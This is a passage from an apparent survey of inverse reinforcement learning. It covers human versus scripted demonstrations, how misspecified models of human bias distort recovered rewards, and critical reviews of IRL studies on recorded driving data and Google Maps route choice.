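Orsini and colleagues caution that two tasks are too few for general conclusions about human data. Both tasks also come from the same collection, and some of their peculiarities come from how it was recorded. The results still show that the source of the demonstrations can change which settings perform best.

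### Robot arms operated by people

Mandlekar and colleagues compared six methods of learning from fixed logs, none of which is IRL. They had both human and machine-generated data for two simulated tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can to a bin. The machine data came from policies saved at regular points during reinforcement learning, so it mixes skilled and poor behaviour. One experienced operator provided 200 human demonstrations, and six operators of varying skill provided 50 each.

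The table shows success rates for the can task, averaged over three seeds. BCQ is an offline reinforcement learning method, so it also uses the recorded rewards. The last column uses 200 recordings by one operator, two from each of 100 starting positions. In one of the two, the operator placed the can correctly, and in the other, the operator deliberately threw it outside the bin.

| Method | Machine data | One skilled operator | Six operators | Successes and failures |
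|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 64.7 | 95.3 | 86.0 | 64.0 |
| Cloning with memory | 68.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| BCQ | 75.3 | 88.7 | 62.7 | 44.7 |

BCQ ranks first on machine data and last on every set of human data. Failures may partly explain this, because the machine data contain many of them, which a method that uses rewards can learn to avoid, while most of the human data do not. But BCQ also does worst on the human data in the last column, where half the recordings are failures and the rewards are therefore informative.

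Mandlekar and colleagues conclude that memory of earlier observations is crucial with human data. On Transport, where two robot arms pass a hammer between them, memory raised cloning's success rate with the skilled operator's data from 17.3% to 71.3%. They had no machine data for that task, because reinforcement learning could not solve it, so the gain may come from the task's length rather than the human operator. On the can task, memory added 4.0 percentage points with machine data, 4.7 with data from one operator and 14.0 with data from six. This suggests that memory helps a learner stay with one operator's style at least as much as it helps capture how a single person's actions depend on the past.

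Human demonstrations can be easier to learn from than scripted ones. Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026), in *SynthDemo-RL*, trained a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They used 50 successful demonstrations per task, either from people or from a scripted controller that was given the exact position of every object. After supervised training, the model succeeded in 97.7% of attempts when trained on human demonstrations and 56.7% when trained on scripted ones. On ten tasks, they also limited the controller to human speeds. This made its movements less jerky, but success rose only from 55.3% to 60.2%, compared with 97.8% with human data.

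Kingetsu and colleagues then continued training both versions in the simulator with PPO, using a reward for completing the task. The two versions reached 97.4% and 96.0%, so this training almost removed the effect of the demonstrator. Adversarial IRL also trains in a simulator, but its reward comes from the demonstrations, so it may not benefit as much.

One compromise is to add noise to an artificial demonstrator. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses both real people and simulated ones with uniform random noise. The real and simulated people earned similar average rewards, respectively 12.3 and 13.1 on a task called Intersection, and 30.3 and 26.6 on Cartpole. The paper does not treat this as evidence that the two make the same kinds of mistake. An average score is easy to match and shows little about whether errors are random or systematic, which matters much more for a recovered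 reward.

### How a wrong model of the person changes the reward

Skalse (2025) argues in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the model of behaviour used to recover a person's reward will always contain errors, because a complete model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

Suppose a person chooses each day between a café and a restaurant. The café gives a reward of 1 on the first step. The restaurant gives a reward of r on the fourth step, so its value is γ³r. The observer knows the café's reward and wants to find r. The person follows the noisy model with γ = 0.5 and β = 4, and the true r is 4. The restaurant is then worth 0.125 × 4 = 0.5, and the log-odds of choosing the café are 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2, so the person goes there on 88% of days. With enough data, the observer solves

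β(1 − γ³r) = 2

for r. The answer depends on the values of γ and β that the observer assumes:

| Assumed γ | Assumed β | Inferred r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −8 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 7 |
| 0.5 | Infinite (perfectly rational) | 8 |

An observer who assumes too much patience concludes that the person likes the restaurant less than the café. An observer who assumes too much noise concludes that the person strongly dislikes the restaurant, since someone who chose that noisily would otherwise go there more often. An observer who assumes perfect rationality has to treat the two options as exactly equal, because the person sometimes picks each.

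All these estimates except the last, which allows any percentage, reproduce the observed 88% if the observer also predicts with the wrong model. But suppose the restaurant opens a branch next to the café, so that both rewards arrive on the first step. The person will now choose the restaurant almost every time, but the observer who assumed γ = 0.9 predicts this on only 22% of days.

### Experiments with simulated biases

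Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested such errors in 14 × 14 grid worlds with seven rewarded squares. They simulated demonstrators that planned only a few steps ahead, misjudged the chance of slipping, or discounted the future hyperbolically, which can make a demonstrator abandon an earlier plan for a nearby reward. A second version of each demonstrator added random noise to its choices. The researchers scored each inferred reward by finding its best policy and measuring what share of the maximum true reward that policy earned.

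The first two methods in the table use a neural network trained to plan like an optimal or a noisy agent. The third uses a network that learned from 7,000 examples with known rewards how to plan like the demonstrator. The method in the last column uses an exact planner that assumes the demonstrator is optimal.

| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes noisy | Network, learns the bias | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
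|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 97.5% |
| Noisy | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 8.7% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 8.7% |
| Average over all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 71.9% |

Random mistakes did far more damage than systematic bias when the method assumed an optimal demonstrator. The score partly explains this, because a policy can earn most of the reward just by finding the best square and staying there, and a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches that square reveals where it is. The same bias could matter more to someone who wanted the relative values of the squares.

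Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their table supports this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner always did better, but not on average, because the exact planner failed badly with several of the noisy demonstrators.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot identify the bias, because any reward can explain any behaviour if the planning rule is unrestricted. For instance, an optimal agent with reward r acts exactly like one that tries to minimise −r. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying some known rewards or by starting from a network trained to plan optimally. Without either of these, the resulting policies earned about 3% of the maximum reward at best.

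In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied separately how much a bias hides the reward and how much harm comes from modelling the bias wrongly. They altered one part of the planning calculation at a time, such as the discount factor or the perceived transition probabilities, then computed exactly how likely each candidate reward was given the behaviour. In small random worlds, treating a biased person as noisily rational could give a worse estimate of the reward than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess.

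If the learner models the demonstrator correctly, most kinds of bias could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality. In one grid world, a far reward is worth 4 and a near one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational agent always goes to the far reward, so its route does not reveal the value of the near one. A short-sighted agent goes to the near reward only if that reward is worth 1.

The same happened in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, where fully identifying the reward would provide ln 4 = 1.386 units of information. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.696 units, and those who planned seven steps ahead revealed 0.004. A better demonstrator can therefore reveal less about the reward, and testing on a suite of near-optimal experts may make some rewards look harder to recover than they would be from people.

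Models that assumed the right kind of bias often beat the noisily rational model, even when the assumed strength was wrong. That is encouraging, but each simulated person had a single bias with a known formula. Real people have several biases at once, and some of these may be unknown.

### How large can the error be?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask what an IRL method can guarantee when its model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong. They call a model ε-robust to an error if every reward that fits the data under the wrong model is within a STARC distance ε of the true reward and some technical conditions hold. This distance ranges from 0 to 1.

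They prove that no model whose predictions are unaffected by shaping is robust to a wrong discount factor for any ε below 0.5, however small the mistake, provided that actions affect what happens next. An analogous result holds for a wrong transition rule. The reason is that shaping is harmless only at the discount factor used to define it. If the observer assumes γ₁ and the person uses γ₂, then

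γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The observer's data cannot rule out the left-hand side. The bracket is harmless at the true discount factor, but the last term adds a reward for reaching s′. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a potential of 1,000, this extra reward is 10. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large and have either sign, two nearly opposite rewards can fit the data equally well, and the true reward cannot be close to both.

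Another of their theorems shows that, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the action probabilities can correspond to an almost opposite reward. This happens when the person is nearly indifferent. A noisy chooser who very slightly prefers tea acts almost exactly like one who very slightly prefers coffee, but their rewards are opposites under STARC, which ignores the size of a reward.

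These are worst-case results. A method that keeps rewards small would not return a potential of 1,000, so a slightly wrong discount factor would do less damage. Such limits do not remove the problem, however. In the café example, a large mistake about the person's patience reversed their inferred preference even though only one number was unknown.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too construct tiny biases that cause huge errors, but these biases affect exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely in practice. Under stronger assumptions they prove that

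E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π*‖π̃)]

θ* and θ̃ are the parameters of the true and inferred rewards, and π* and π̃ are the person's real policy and the assumed one, both computed for the true reward. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action falls as the parameters move away from their best values. A better model of the person then gives a tighter limit on the reward error. Hong and colleagues report that small modelling errors caused only small reward errors in grid worlds and the Lunar Lander game, including with real human demonstrations.

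Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes only one reward fits best, which is rarely true, and that rewards with opposite effects can have parameters that are close together. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their condition on c fails even in some simple navigation problems.

The two results also define a small error differently. In the café example, the difference between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 may look moderate, but with the true r of 4, the wrong model predicts a café visit in about 0.05% of choices instead of 88%. Hong and colleagues would count that as a large error, so their bound would allow a large mistake in r. Their result is more useful to someone who can restrict the reward to a few identifiable parameters and test the model's predictions on people whose goals are known. Otherwise, Skalse and Abate's theorems are a good reason not to treat a close fit to behaviour as evidence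 of what someone wants.

### The case for trained experts

Trained demonstrators let an experimenter change one thing at a time. Chan and colleagues point out that experimenters cannot recruit a person with exactly one chosen bias or directly observe a person's true reward. Asking people what they want does not solve this, because their answers may be biased too. With a trained demonstrator, the experimenter knows both the reward and the planning rule, and can tell whether an error came from the data, the model of behaviour or the learning algorithm.

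Artificial demonstrations also usually take less human labor to produce. The scripted controller of Kingetsu and colleagues worked without an operator and produced a usable demonstration every 0.4 to 3.4 minutes, depending on the group of tasks. Artificial data can also be made from human demonstrations. According to *Physical AI* (2026), MimicGen adapted about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 across 18 tasks, and policies trained on them did about as well as policies trained on additional human demonstrations. The adapted data keep human habits, which a trained expert would lack.

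Trained agents save effort as demonstrators only on tasks that a machine can already do. Mandlekar and colleagues used five simulated tasks, all of which people could demonstrate, but reinforcement learning solved only two of them, even after substantial tuning. A benchmark restricted to trained agents therefore leaves out many of the tasks for which demonstrations are most useful. If a method is meant to learn from people, it makes sense to use trained agents to find its faults and then repeat the main comparison, including the tuning, on human data.

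## Recorded human driving

Traffic recordings contain thousands of people pursuing their own goals on real roads, and driving has become the most studied use of IRL with real demonstrators. Nobody knows the reward that any of these drivers follows, so researchers cannot calculate lost value as they could on the simulated highway described earlier. Instead, they compare a model's movements with the recorded ones. The difference can be small because the reward is right, or because researchers gave the model much of the answer during the test, such as where the car ended up or what the other cars did next.

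### The recordings and their noise

| Dataset | Place | Source of the tracks |
|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | US roads, including highways US-101 and I-80 | Fixed cameras on tall buildings |
| highD | Six sites on German motorways | Drones, 25 frames a second |
| INTERACTION | Roundabouts, merges and junctions in several countries | Mostly drones |
| pNEUMA | Central Athens | A swarm of drones |
| Waymo Open Motion | US city streets | Sensors on Waymo's self-driving cars |
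| nuPlan | Four cities | Sensors on cars with expert human drivers |

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, prefer recordings that drivers do not know about, because people may drive differently when someone is watching. That favours footage from drones and fixed cameras over recordings of nuPlan's own drivers, who supplied more than 1,500 hours according to *CarPlanner* (2025). But these cameras record each car only briefly. The average highD track lasts 14.34 seconds, and Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get 50 to 70 seconds per car from a 640-metre stretch of US-101. Even 70 seconds is little evidence about one person's preferences.

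All these datasets record positions, and small position errors become large errors in speed and acceleration. Suppose each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, and frames are Δt apart. Subtracting successive positions, and then successive speeds, gives

speed error = √2 σ/Δt

acceleration error = √6 σ/Δt²

At NGSIM's ten frames a second, position errors of 10 cm produce errors of about 1.4 m/s in speed and 24 m/s² in acceleration if they are independent between frames. An ordinary car cannot brake nearly that hard. Real errors are similar from one frame to the next, so the effect is smaller, but still large enough to matter. Song (2026) chose highD for *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* because earlier analyses had found much more acceleration noise in NGSIM, and more physically impossible jerk (the rate at which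 acceleration changes). An IRL method that did not account for this noise would recover a reward that gives little weight to a smooth ride.

Huang and colleagues reduce the noise by fitting a cubic curve to the positions in each two-second window. In the example above, taking speed and acceleration from the fitted curves would cut the errors to about 0.09 m/s and 0.13 m/s². Smoothing also flattens brief, hard braking, so it can make drivers look gentler than they were.

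### Reward features and measures of fit

Most of these studies assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, and IRL supplies the weights. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model cars merging on I-80. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, model cars at roundabouts, and Siebinga and colleagues test a reward from an earlier controller for self-driving cars. Their features overlap only partly:

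| | Speed | Comfort | Risk and headway | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Speed itself | Acceleration, jerk | Time gaps ahead and behind, collisions | Braking forced on others |
| Sun and colleagues | Difference from the speed limit | Acceleration, jerk | Closeness to other cars, gap to the car ahead | Short-term goal, courtesy |
| Wu and colleagues | Difference from the speed limit | Acceleration, jerk | Predicted distance to the other car | None |
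| Siebinga and colleagues | Difference from the driver's top recorded speed | None | Closeness to other cars | Lane centre, road edge |

Huang and colleagues measure the risk ahead as exp(−h), where h is the number of seconds the car would need to reach the current position of the car in front. The risk is 0.14 at two seconds, 0.37 at one second and 0.61 at half a second.

The most common measure of fit is displacement error, the distance in metres between the predicted and recorded positions, either averaged over the trajectory or measured at its end. Feature deviation is the difference between the model's and the human's totals for features such as acceleration or jerk, as a share of the human's total. Collision rate is how often the model's car hits something.

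Some studies also report the likelihood of the recorded track under the fitted model. Since nobody can list every possible track, they compare it with a sample of candidates:

P(recorded track) = exp(R(recorded track)) / Σ exp(R(candidate))

The likelihood of a recorded track depends on the sampled alternatives it is compared with. If the track has a reward of 1 and each of nine alternatives has a reward of 0, the track's probability is 0.23. With 99 such alternatives, it is 0.03, although the reward function is the same. Likelihoods from studies that use different alternatives are therefore not comparable.

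Any of these measures can come from an open-loop or a closed-loop test. In an open-loop test, the model predicts a few seconds from a recorded moment, then returns to the recording for its next prediction, so its errors don't carry over. In a closed-loop test, the model drives and continues from wherever its decisions have taken it, which is why only this kind of test can reveal the drift that makes cloned policies fail.

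### Shared and personal rewards on NGSIM

Huang and colleagues asked whether drivers have different rewards or can share one. They chose 100 cars on US-101, half of which changed lanes, and cut each drive into 50 five-second scenes. For each scene, they generated up to 33 candidate tracks, one for each combination of 11 final speeds and up to three lanes. They simulated each candidate among the surrounding cars. Each surrounding car followed its recorded track until the gap ahead became too small, after which the intelligent driver model (IDM), a car-following formula, controlled it.

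The fit adjusts the weights until the candidates' average features, weighted by their probabilities, match those of the human tracks. Because real driving is rougher than the candidates, which are smooth polynomial curves, Huang and colleagues replaced each human track with a polynomial that had the same start and end. This makes the fit possible, but the comfort weights then describe these smoother curves rather than the recorded driving.

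For each driver, they fitted a personal reward to 35 scenes and tested it on the other 15. They fitted a general reward to 150 tracks from 20 cars. The table gives the error in metres at the end of the five seconds. The last three columns give the error without the feature for braking forced on others, with the other cars replaying their recorded tracks, and with forecasts in place of those cars' recorded futures.

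| Reward | Full model | No interaction feature | Other cars replayed | Other cars forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| General | 2.68 | 3.41 | 3.17 | 2.72 |

IDM combined with a lane-changing rule had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant velocity gave 4.99. But the scoring favoured the IRL models, because Huang and colleagues took their three most probable candidates for each scene and counted only the one closest to the truth, while the other two methods produced only one prediction.

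Allowing three guesses helps the model considerably. Raising a candidate's final speed by 1 m/s moves its end point by 2.5 metres, so three neighbouring speeds cover about 7.5 metres of one lane. The guesses can also be in three different lanes, so the error could be small even if the model gave its highest probability to staying in lane and the driver changed lanes. Scoring only the most probable candidate would have made the comparison fair.

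The advantage of personal rewards should also be discounted somewhat, because most test scenes overlapped with training scenes. Fifty five-second scenes spaced evenly over a 60-second drive start about 1.1 seconds apart, so neighbours share almost four seconds. With 35 scenes drawn at random for training, about nine in ten test scenes have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A personal reward with seven adjustable weights can't memorise scenes in detail, but it can adapt to the traffic that one car met in that minute. Fitting to the first part of each drive and testing on the last would be a better test of lasting preferences. *VISTA-DZ* (2026), a study of drivers approaching traffic signals, also tests its models on drivers left out of training, which shows how well they work for new drivers.

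The last two columns show that replaying the other cars slightly improved the fit to the training scenes but made the test error worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that this happens because a replayed car cannot brake to let anyone in. A lane change into a modest gap, which real drivers do make, then looks like a crash, and its low reward in effect removes it from the alternatives. This makes the human's actual choice look more probable than it was.

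Testing with forecasts of the other cars' movements is closest to real use, since a car on the road does not know what its neighbours will do next. Under this condition, the personal reward's advantage shrinks from 0.62 to 0.41 metres. Huang and colleagues also caution that their reward only ranks ready-made candidates and may not work for ordinary reinforcement learning. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists both ranking candidates and reinforcement learning as uses for recovered rewards, but success at ranking is weak evidence that a reward can train a new driver.

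### Merges and roundabouts

Sun and colleagues used 80 merges for training and 54 for testing. Their model first predicts a decision, such as whether a car will merge in front of another or behind it, and then the car's trajectory. Each decision has its own reward, because a driver who squeezes in front may care less about comfort than one who waits.

To test the decisions, they cut 2,000 short extracts from the 54 test merges and gave each model four candidate motions, one of which was the recorded one. Lower scores are better:

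| Error | Hidden Markov model | Neural network | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the recorded motion | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| False alarms about aggressive driving | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Missed dangers | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.070 |
| Total | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.205 |

IRL has the best total but the worst score on what the driver actually did. Its error of 0.112 means it gave the recorded motion a probability of about 0.67, compared with 0.76 for the neural network. IRL's lead comes from the other two rows, which weight mistakes by their consequences. That weighting may be right for a safety system, but a lead that depends on it is poor evidence that IRL models drivers better.

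Sun and colleagues report an average error of 0.62 metres over three seconds for the predicted tracks, but they tested only 20 merges and give no figure for another method. The model is also given the other car's future track. This makes sense if the other car is self-driving, because its planned track is then available. In NGSIM, however, a person drove that car too, and its recorded track includes that person's reaction to the merge. If the car slows to open a gap, that is strong evidence that another car is about to merge.

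Wu and colleagues compared four IRL methods on roundabouts, training them on 80 tracks of cars driving freely and 150 pairs of interacting cars. Their own method samples candidate tracks once and reuses them throughout the fit. A second method approximates the alternative tracks from the neighbourhood of the recorded track, and a third uses only the single best track. The fourth, guided cost learning, uses neural networks in place of hand-chosen features. The table gives the average displacement in metres at the training site and at merges with a different road layout.

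| Method | Free driving, same site | Free driving, new site | Interaction, same site | Interaction, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Neighbourhood of recorded track | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Single best track | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

An error of seven centimetres for a human driver's track is surprisingly small, probably in part because Wu and colleagues define the alternatives to a recorded track as those with the same start and goal. A model given the car's end point only has to predict how the car gets there. A self-driving car does not have this information when another driver approaches a roundabout.

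Their likelihood comparison has a similar weakness. They find that the recorded tracks have a higher likelihood under their own reward than under any other in the comparison, but they calculate all the likelihoods on candidates from their own sampler.

The results at new sites are more useful, because few of these studies test outside the original site. Errors in free driving roughly tripled or quadrupled for the three methods with hand-chosen features, but stayed below a metre. Guided cost learning failed badly, which Wu and colleagues partly attribute to the small training set. A few sensible features therefore seem to transfer better than a network trained on 80 tracks, though a network trained on far more data might do better.

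### Does the model make the same manoeuvre?

Average distance from the recorded track can hide serious mistakes, because a predicted car that drifts into its neighbour may be only a metre off. Siebinga and colleagues therefore first check whether the model makes the same manoeuvre as the human, and then, for acceptable manoeuvres, whether it keeps similar safety margins.

Siebinga and colleagues applied this to a reward replicated from a well-known controller that predicts how human drivers will respond to a self-driving car. They extracted 5,581 changes to the left lane from highD and fitted a separate reward to each. The fit failed for 2,302 of them, or 41%. In nearly all the failures, the fitting was moving towards a reward for departing from the driver's preferred speed, which the researchers had assumed was the top speed in the recording.

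They then put each of the 3,279 remaining models in the scene that had supplied its reward and let it drive. The models also knew the future tracks of all the adjacent cars. Every human had changed lanes safely:

| Model's behaviour | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind another car | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

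The method reproduced 24% of the original lane changes, with failed fits included in the total. Even the lane changes it reproduced were too aggressive. At the moment of crossing into the new lane, the average inverse time to collision was 0.47 per second for the models and 0.19 for the humans. These values correspond to about 2.1 and 5.3 seconds before hitting the car ahead if neither car changed speed.

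#### What the reward could not explain

Siebinga and colleagues examined individual tracks to find out why. In some, a driver moved into a slow, crowded left lane to overtake a truck much farther ahead. This move is a disadvantage at first and a benefit only later. The model planned only five frames (0.2 seconds) ahead, or six metres of road at highD's average speed of about 30 m/s, so no choice of weights would make the manoeuvre worthwhile.

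In others, fitting the weights made the results worse. The reward penalises closeness to other cars within a zone of fixed shape. Drivers often enter that zone safely when they change lanes, so the reward can fit their behaviour only if collisions have a low weight. The resulting model does little to avoid other cars. It stays in its lane, where the penalty is lower at first, and eventually hits the car in front, a crash that the demonstrator had changed lanes to avoid.

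The reward also has no term for the German rule that drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free. Siebinga and colleagues therefore left out lane changes to the right, so the 40.2% comes from manoeuvres that the reward might have explained. The reward did not reproduce ordinary car-following either. People let the gap to the car ahead grow and shrink around a preferred distance, while most of the models that stayed in lane just closed in.

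These results count against this reward, but they do not show that IRL fails on driving in general. Each model learned from a single lane change and planned over an extremely short horizon. Siebinga and colleagues expect more data to help only slightly because they see the features as the main problem. They suggest replacing distance with time to collision, and leave longer horizons for later work. Some of the collisions may also involve cars behind the model's car, which replayed their recorded motion and could not brake to avoid hitting the model's car.

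### Closed-loop tests and cars that do not react

Replayed traffic becomes a bigger problem the longer a model drives. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s and a second car follows 30 metres behind at the same speed. If the model drives the front car 2 m/s slower than the recorded human did, the replayed car hits it from behind after 15 seconds, whereas a real driver would have slowed down.

The nuPlan simulator offers both replayed traffic and cars controlled by IDM. *CaRL* (2025) compares the two by having a controller follow the recorded human track in each. On nuPlan's scale of 0 to 100, which combines progress, safety margins, speed limits and comfort, the human's drive scores 93.5 with replayed cars and 80.3 with IDM cars. The target path was the same in both cases, but the IDM cars did not behave as the recorded cars had when the human chose it. PDM-Closed, a planner made of hand-written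 rules, scores over 92 in both settings. A high closed-loop score therefore does not measure how closely a planner resembles a human driver.

IDM cars are also unrealistic, since they adjust their speed by a formula and do not negotiate. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces them with cars whose reactions are learned from data. On its hard scenarios, this change alone reverses the order of two planners, with PDM-Closed falling from 75.2 to 67.3 and the learned Diffusion-Planner rising from 68.8 to 75.7.

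*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a recovered reward on public roads. A search algorithm with a hand-written reward proposes candidate trajectories, and a neural network chooses the most human-like one. The network learned its reward from 1,360 hours of expert driving by maximum-entropy IRL. In training, the candidate closest to the human's trajectory counted as the human's choice.

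Tomov and colleagues tested the planner in closed loop on more than 7,000 nuPlan scenarios and then on more than 500 miles of real driving. They used replayed cars in the simulator, but kept each run to 20 seconds and did not count most collisions from behind as the planner's fault. They report the best balance of safety, progress and comfort among the planners they compared. These results are much stronger evidence of practical use than a small displacement error, but they are evidence about the whole system, because the search removed most dangerous candidates before the planner applied the recovered reward. The planner also controlled only speed along a fixed path, and all the tests took place around Las Vegas.

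Closed-loop tests can show trade-offs between progress and rule-following that open-loop tests cannot, because the recording in an open-loop test fixes how far the car travels. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through highway roadworks, two planners that did not use IRL had almost the same closed-loop score, but one got further along the route and the other broke fewer rules. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses both kinds of test to evaluate a reward-like scoring model that learns from moments when a human took over from a self-driving car. It checks the scoring model's choices against 15,202 frames of expert driving, then tests a driving model trained with the scoring model in a closed-loop simulator.

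### New places and rare manoeuvres

A model can also do well because it has seen the road before. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) trained driving models on the usual data split and on one that kept test locations separate. DiffusionDrive scored 6.9 points higher when trained on the usual split than on the other, in new scenes at places the usual split had covered in training. These models plan directly from sensor data and recover no reward, but an IRL model fitted and tested on one stretch of US-101 could benefit in the same way.

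Some recent studies test what they learn from one set of roads on another. *DRIVE* (2025) infers driving constraints from drone recordings of German junctions and also tests them on motorways and roundabouts, with maximum-entropy IRL as one of its baselines. *NOVA* (2026), which does not use IRL, searches for a formula for drivers' lane-change preferences and tests it across NGSIM's two highways. Its accuracy, averaged over left changes, right changes and staying in lane, was 74.2% when the formula was found on I-80 and tested on US-101. It was 66.9% in the other direction, where the formula recognised fewer than half of the changes to the right.

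Song's study is open-loop and uses only highD. It tests four IRL models on predicting cut-ins, in which a driver moves into a tight gap in front of another car. The most accurate model was right 76.4% of the time, but always predicting that the driver will stay in lane would be right 78.5% of the time. Song argues that accuracy is the wrong measure for rare events, because a useful warning system will inevitably give some false alarms. That is reasonable, but the most accurate model also scores only 0.33 on F1, which balances false alarms against missed cut-ins, while always predicting a cut-in would score 0.35. The model that uses recent traffic history scores 0.45.

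Song's comparison of the best IRL model with an older physics-based model is doubtful. Song reports that 51.0% of the IRL model's predicted cut-ins were real, against only 4.4% of the older model's. But Song also reports that the older model correctly predicted 39.0% of cut-ins and 74.3% of the cases in which drivers stayed in their lane. With 21.5% cut-ins in the data, about 29% of the older model's predicted cut-ins should have been real. The reported figures therefore cannot all describe the same test set, and the claimed elevenfold improvement is unreliable.

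### Features that the analyst chose

A weighted sum of named features is attractive because people can interpret it, but the weights can mislead when the fit limits their range. Song interprets a weight of 2.000 on safety as a sign that drivers cut in mainly when it seems safe, and equal weights on comfort and efficiency as a sign that they are reluctant to leave a smooth lane. The fit restricted every weight to between −2 and 2, and all three reached the limit, so their equality reflects the restriction and is little evidence of which feature matters most to drivers.

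Song's model is also meant to describe a contest between two drivers, but in three of its four versions the reward for cutting in is the same whether or not the other driver yields, so the other driver's predicted response cancels out of the calculation. These versions can predict cut-ins, but their success is not evidence that drivers anticipate each other's reactions.

Weights can also change with the data and the other features in the sum. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the weight on jerk was 0.363 for free driving and 0.007 for interacting cars, with the weight on acceleration set to 1 in both. Drivers may care less about a smooth ride when they are negotiating a merge. But the difference could also arise because the fit for interacting cars used a different roundabout and two extra features, and because each feature was scaled by its largest value in the data. The weights alone are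 not enough to distinguish these explanations.

*SocialTraj* (2025) reduces a driver's preferences to a single angle that sets the balance between the driver's own interests and those of others. A short track may be enough to estimate this angle, but every difference between drivers is then treated as a difference in selfishness. For example, a driver who leaves a large gap because of worn brakes would look considerate. A neural network like the one in *TreeIRL* avoids the need to choose a short list of features, but nobody can read the resulting reward as a list of preferences.

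## Judging a recovered reward when the true one is unknown

Researchers can calculate reward distances, regret and ground-truth returns only when they know the true reward, and nobody knows it for real subjects such as commuters or meerkats. They can still test whether a recovered reward predicts new behaviour, ask people whether they agree with its rankings, or examine which inputs change it. They can also test the method on a realistic system whose reward they chose themselves. A wrong reward can pass any one of these checks.

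### Predicting held-out behaviour

The displacement errors in the driving studies are one form of this check. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) ran a much larger test on route choice, fitting rewards to trips that people made with the app's navigation switched on. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are turns. The training set had 110 million routes, and the evaluation set had 10 million from other dates in the same two-week period.

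They used three scores. Exact match is the share of trips for which the predicted route, the one with the highest reward, matches the recorded route in every segment. Overlap is the number of segments the two routes share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the recorded route has ten segments and the predicted route shares eight of them and adds four others, the overlap is 8/14, or 0.57. The third score is a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the recorded route.

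The table shows results for driving in nine metropolitan areas. The last four rewards come from the paper's own IRL method, which assumes that drivers choose noisily over the next few turns and optimally after that.

| Reward | Loss | Exact match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | – | 40.3% | 0.657 |
| Travel time and hand-set penalties | – | 42.7% | 0.682 |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3.93 | 45.5% | 0.697 |
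| Neural network | 3.59 | 46.3% | 0.696 |
| Separate number for each segment | 26.75 | 49.3% | 0.710 |
| Neural network and separate numbers | 2.88 | 50.3% | 0.709 |

The reward with a separate number for each segment has by far the worst loss, but it comes second on exact match and first on overlap. One possible reason is that the loss depends on the scale of the reward, while the other two scores do not. Suppose a driver takes a route with a reward of −12 when the only other route has −10. The noisy model gives the driver's choice a probability of 0.12, for a loss of 2.1. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the predicted route the same but raises the loss to 20. A few wrong predictions made with high probability can therefore dominate the average loss. This matters for forecasting how many drivers will use each road, but not for recommending a single route.

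If 60% of drivers between two places take one route and 40% take another, no single recommendation can match more than 60% of them, so an exact match of 50% does not mean that the reward is wrong half the time. Comparing the recovered reward's score with those of other rewards is more informative than the score alone. Worldwide, exact match rose from 42.8% with the hand-set penalties to 49.6% with the recovered reward, which Barnes and colleagues report as a relative gain of 15.9%.

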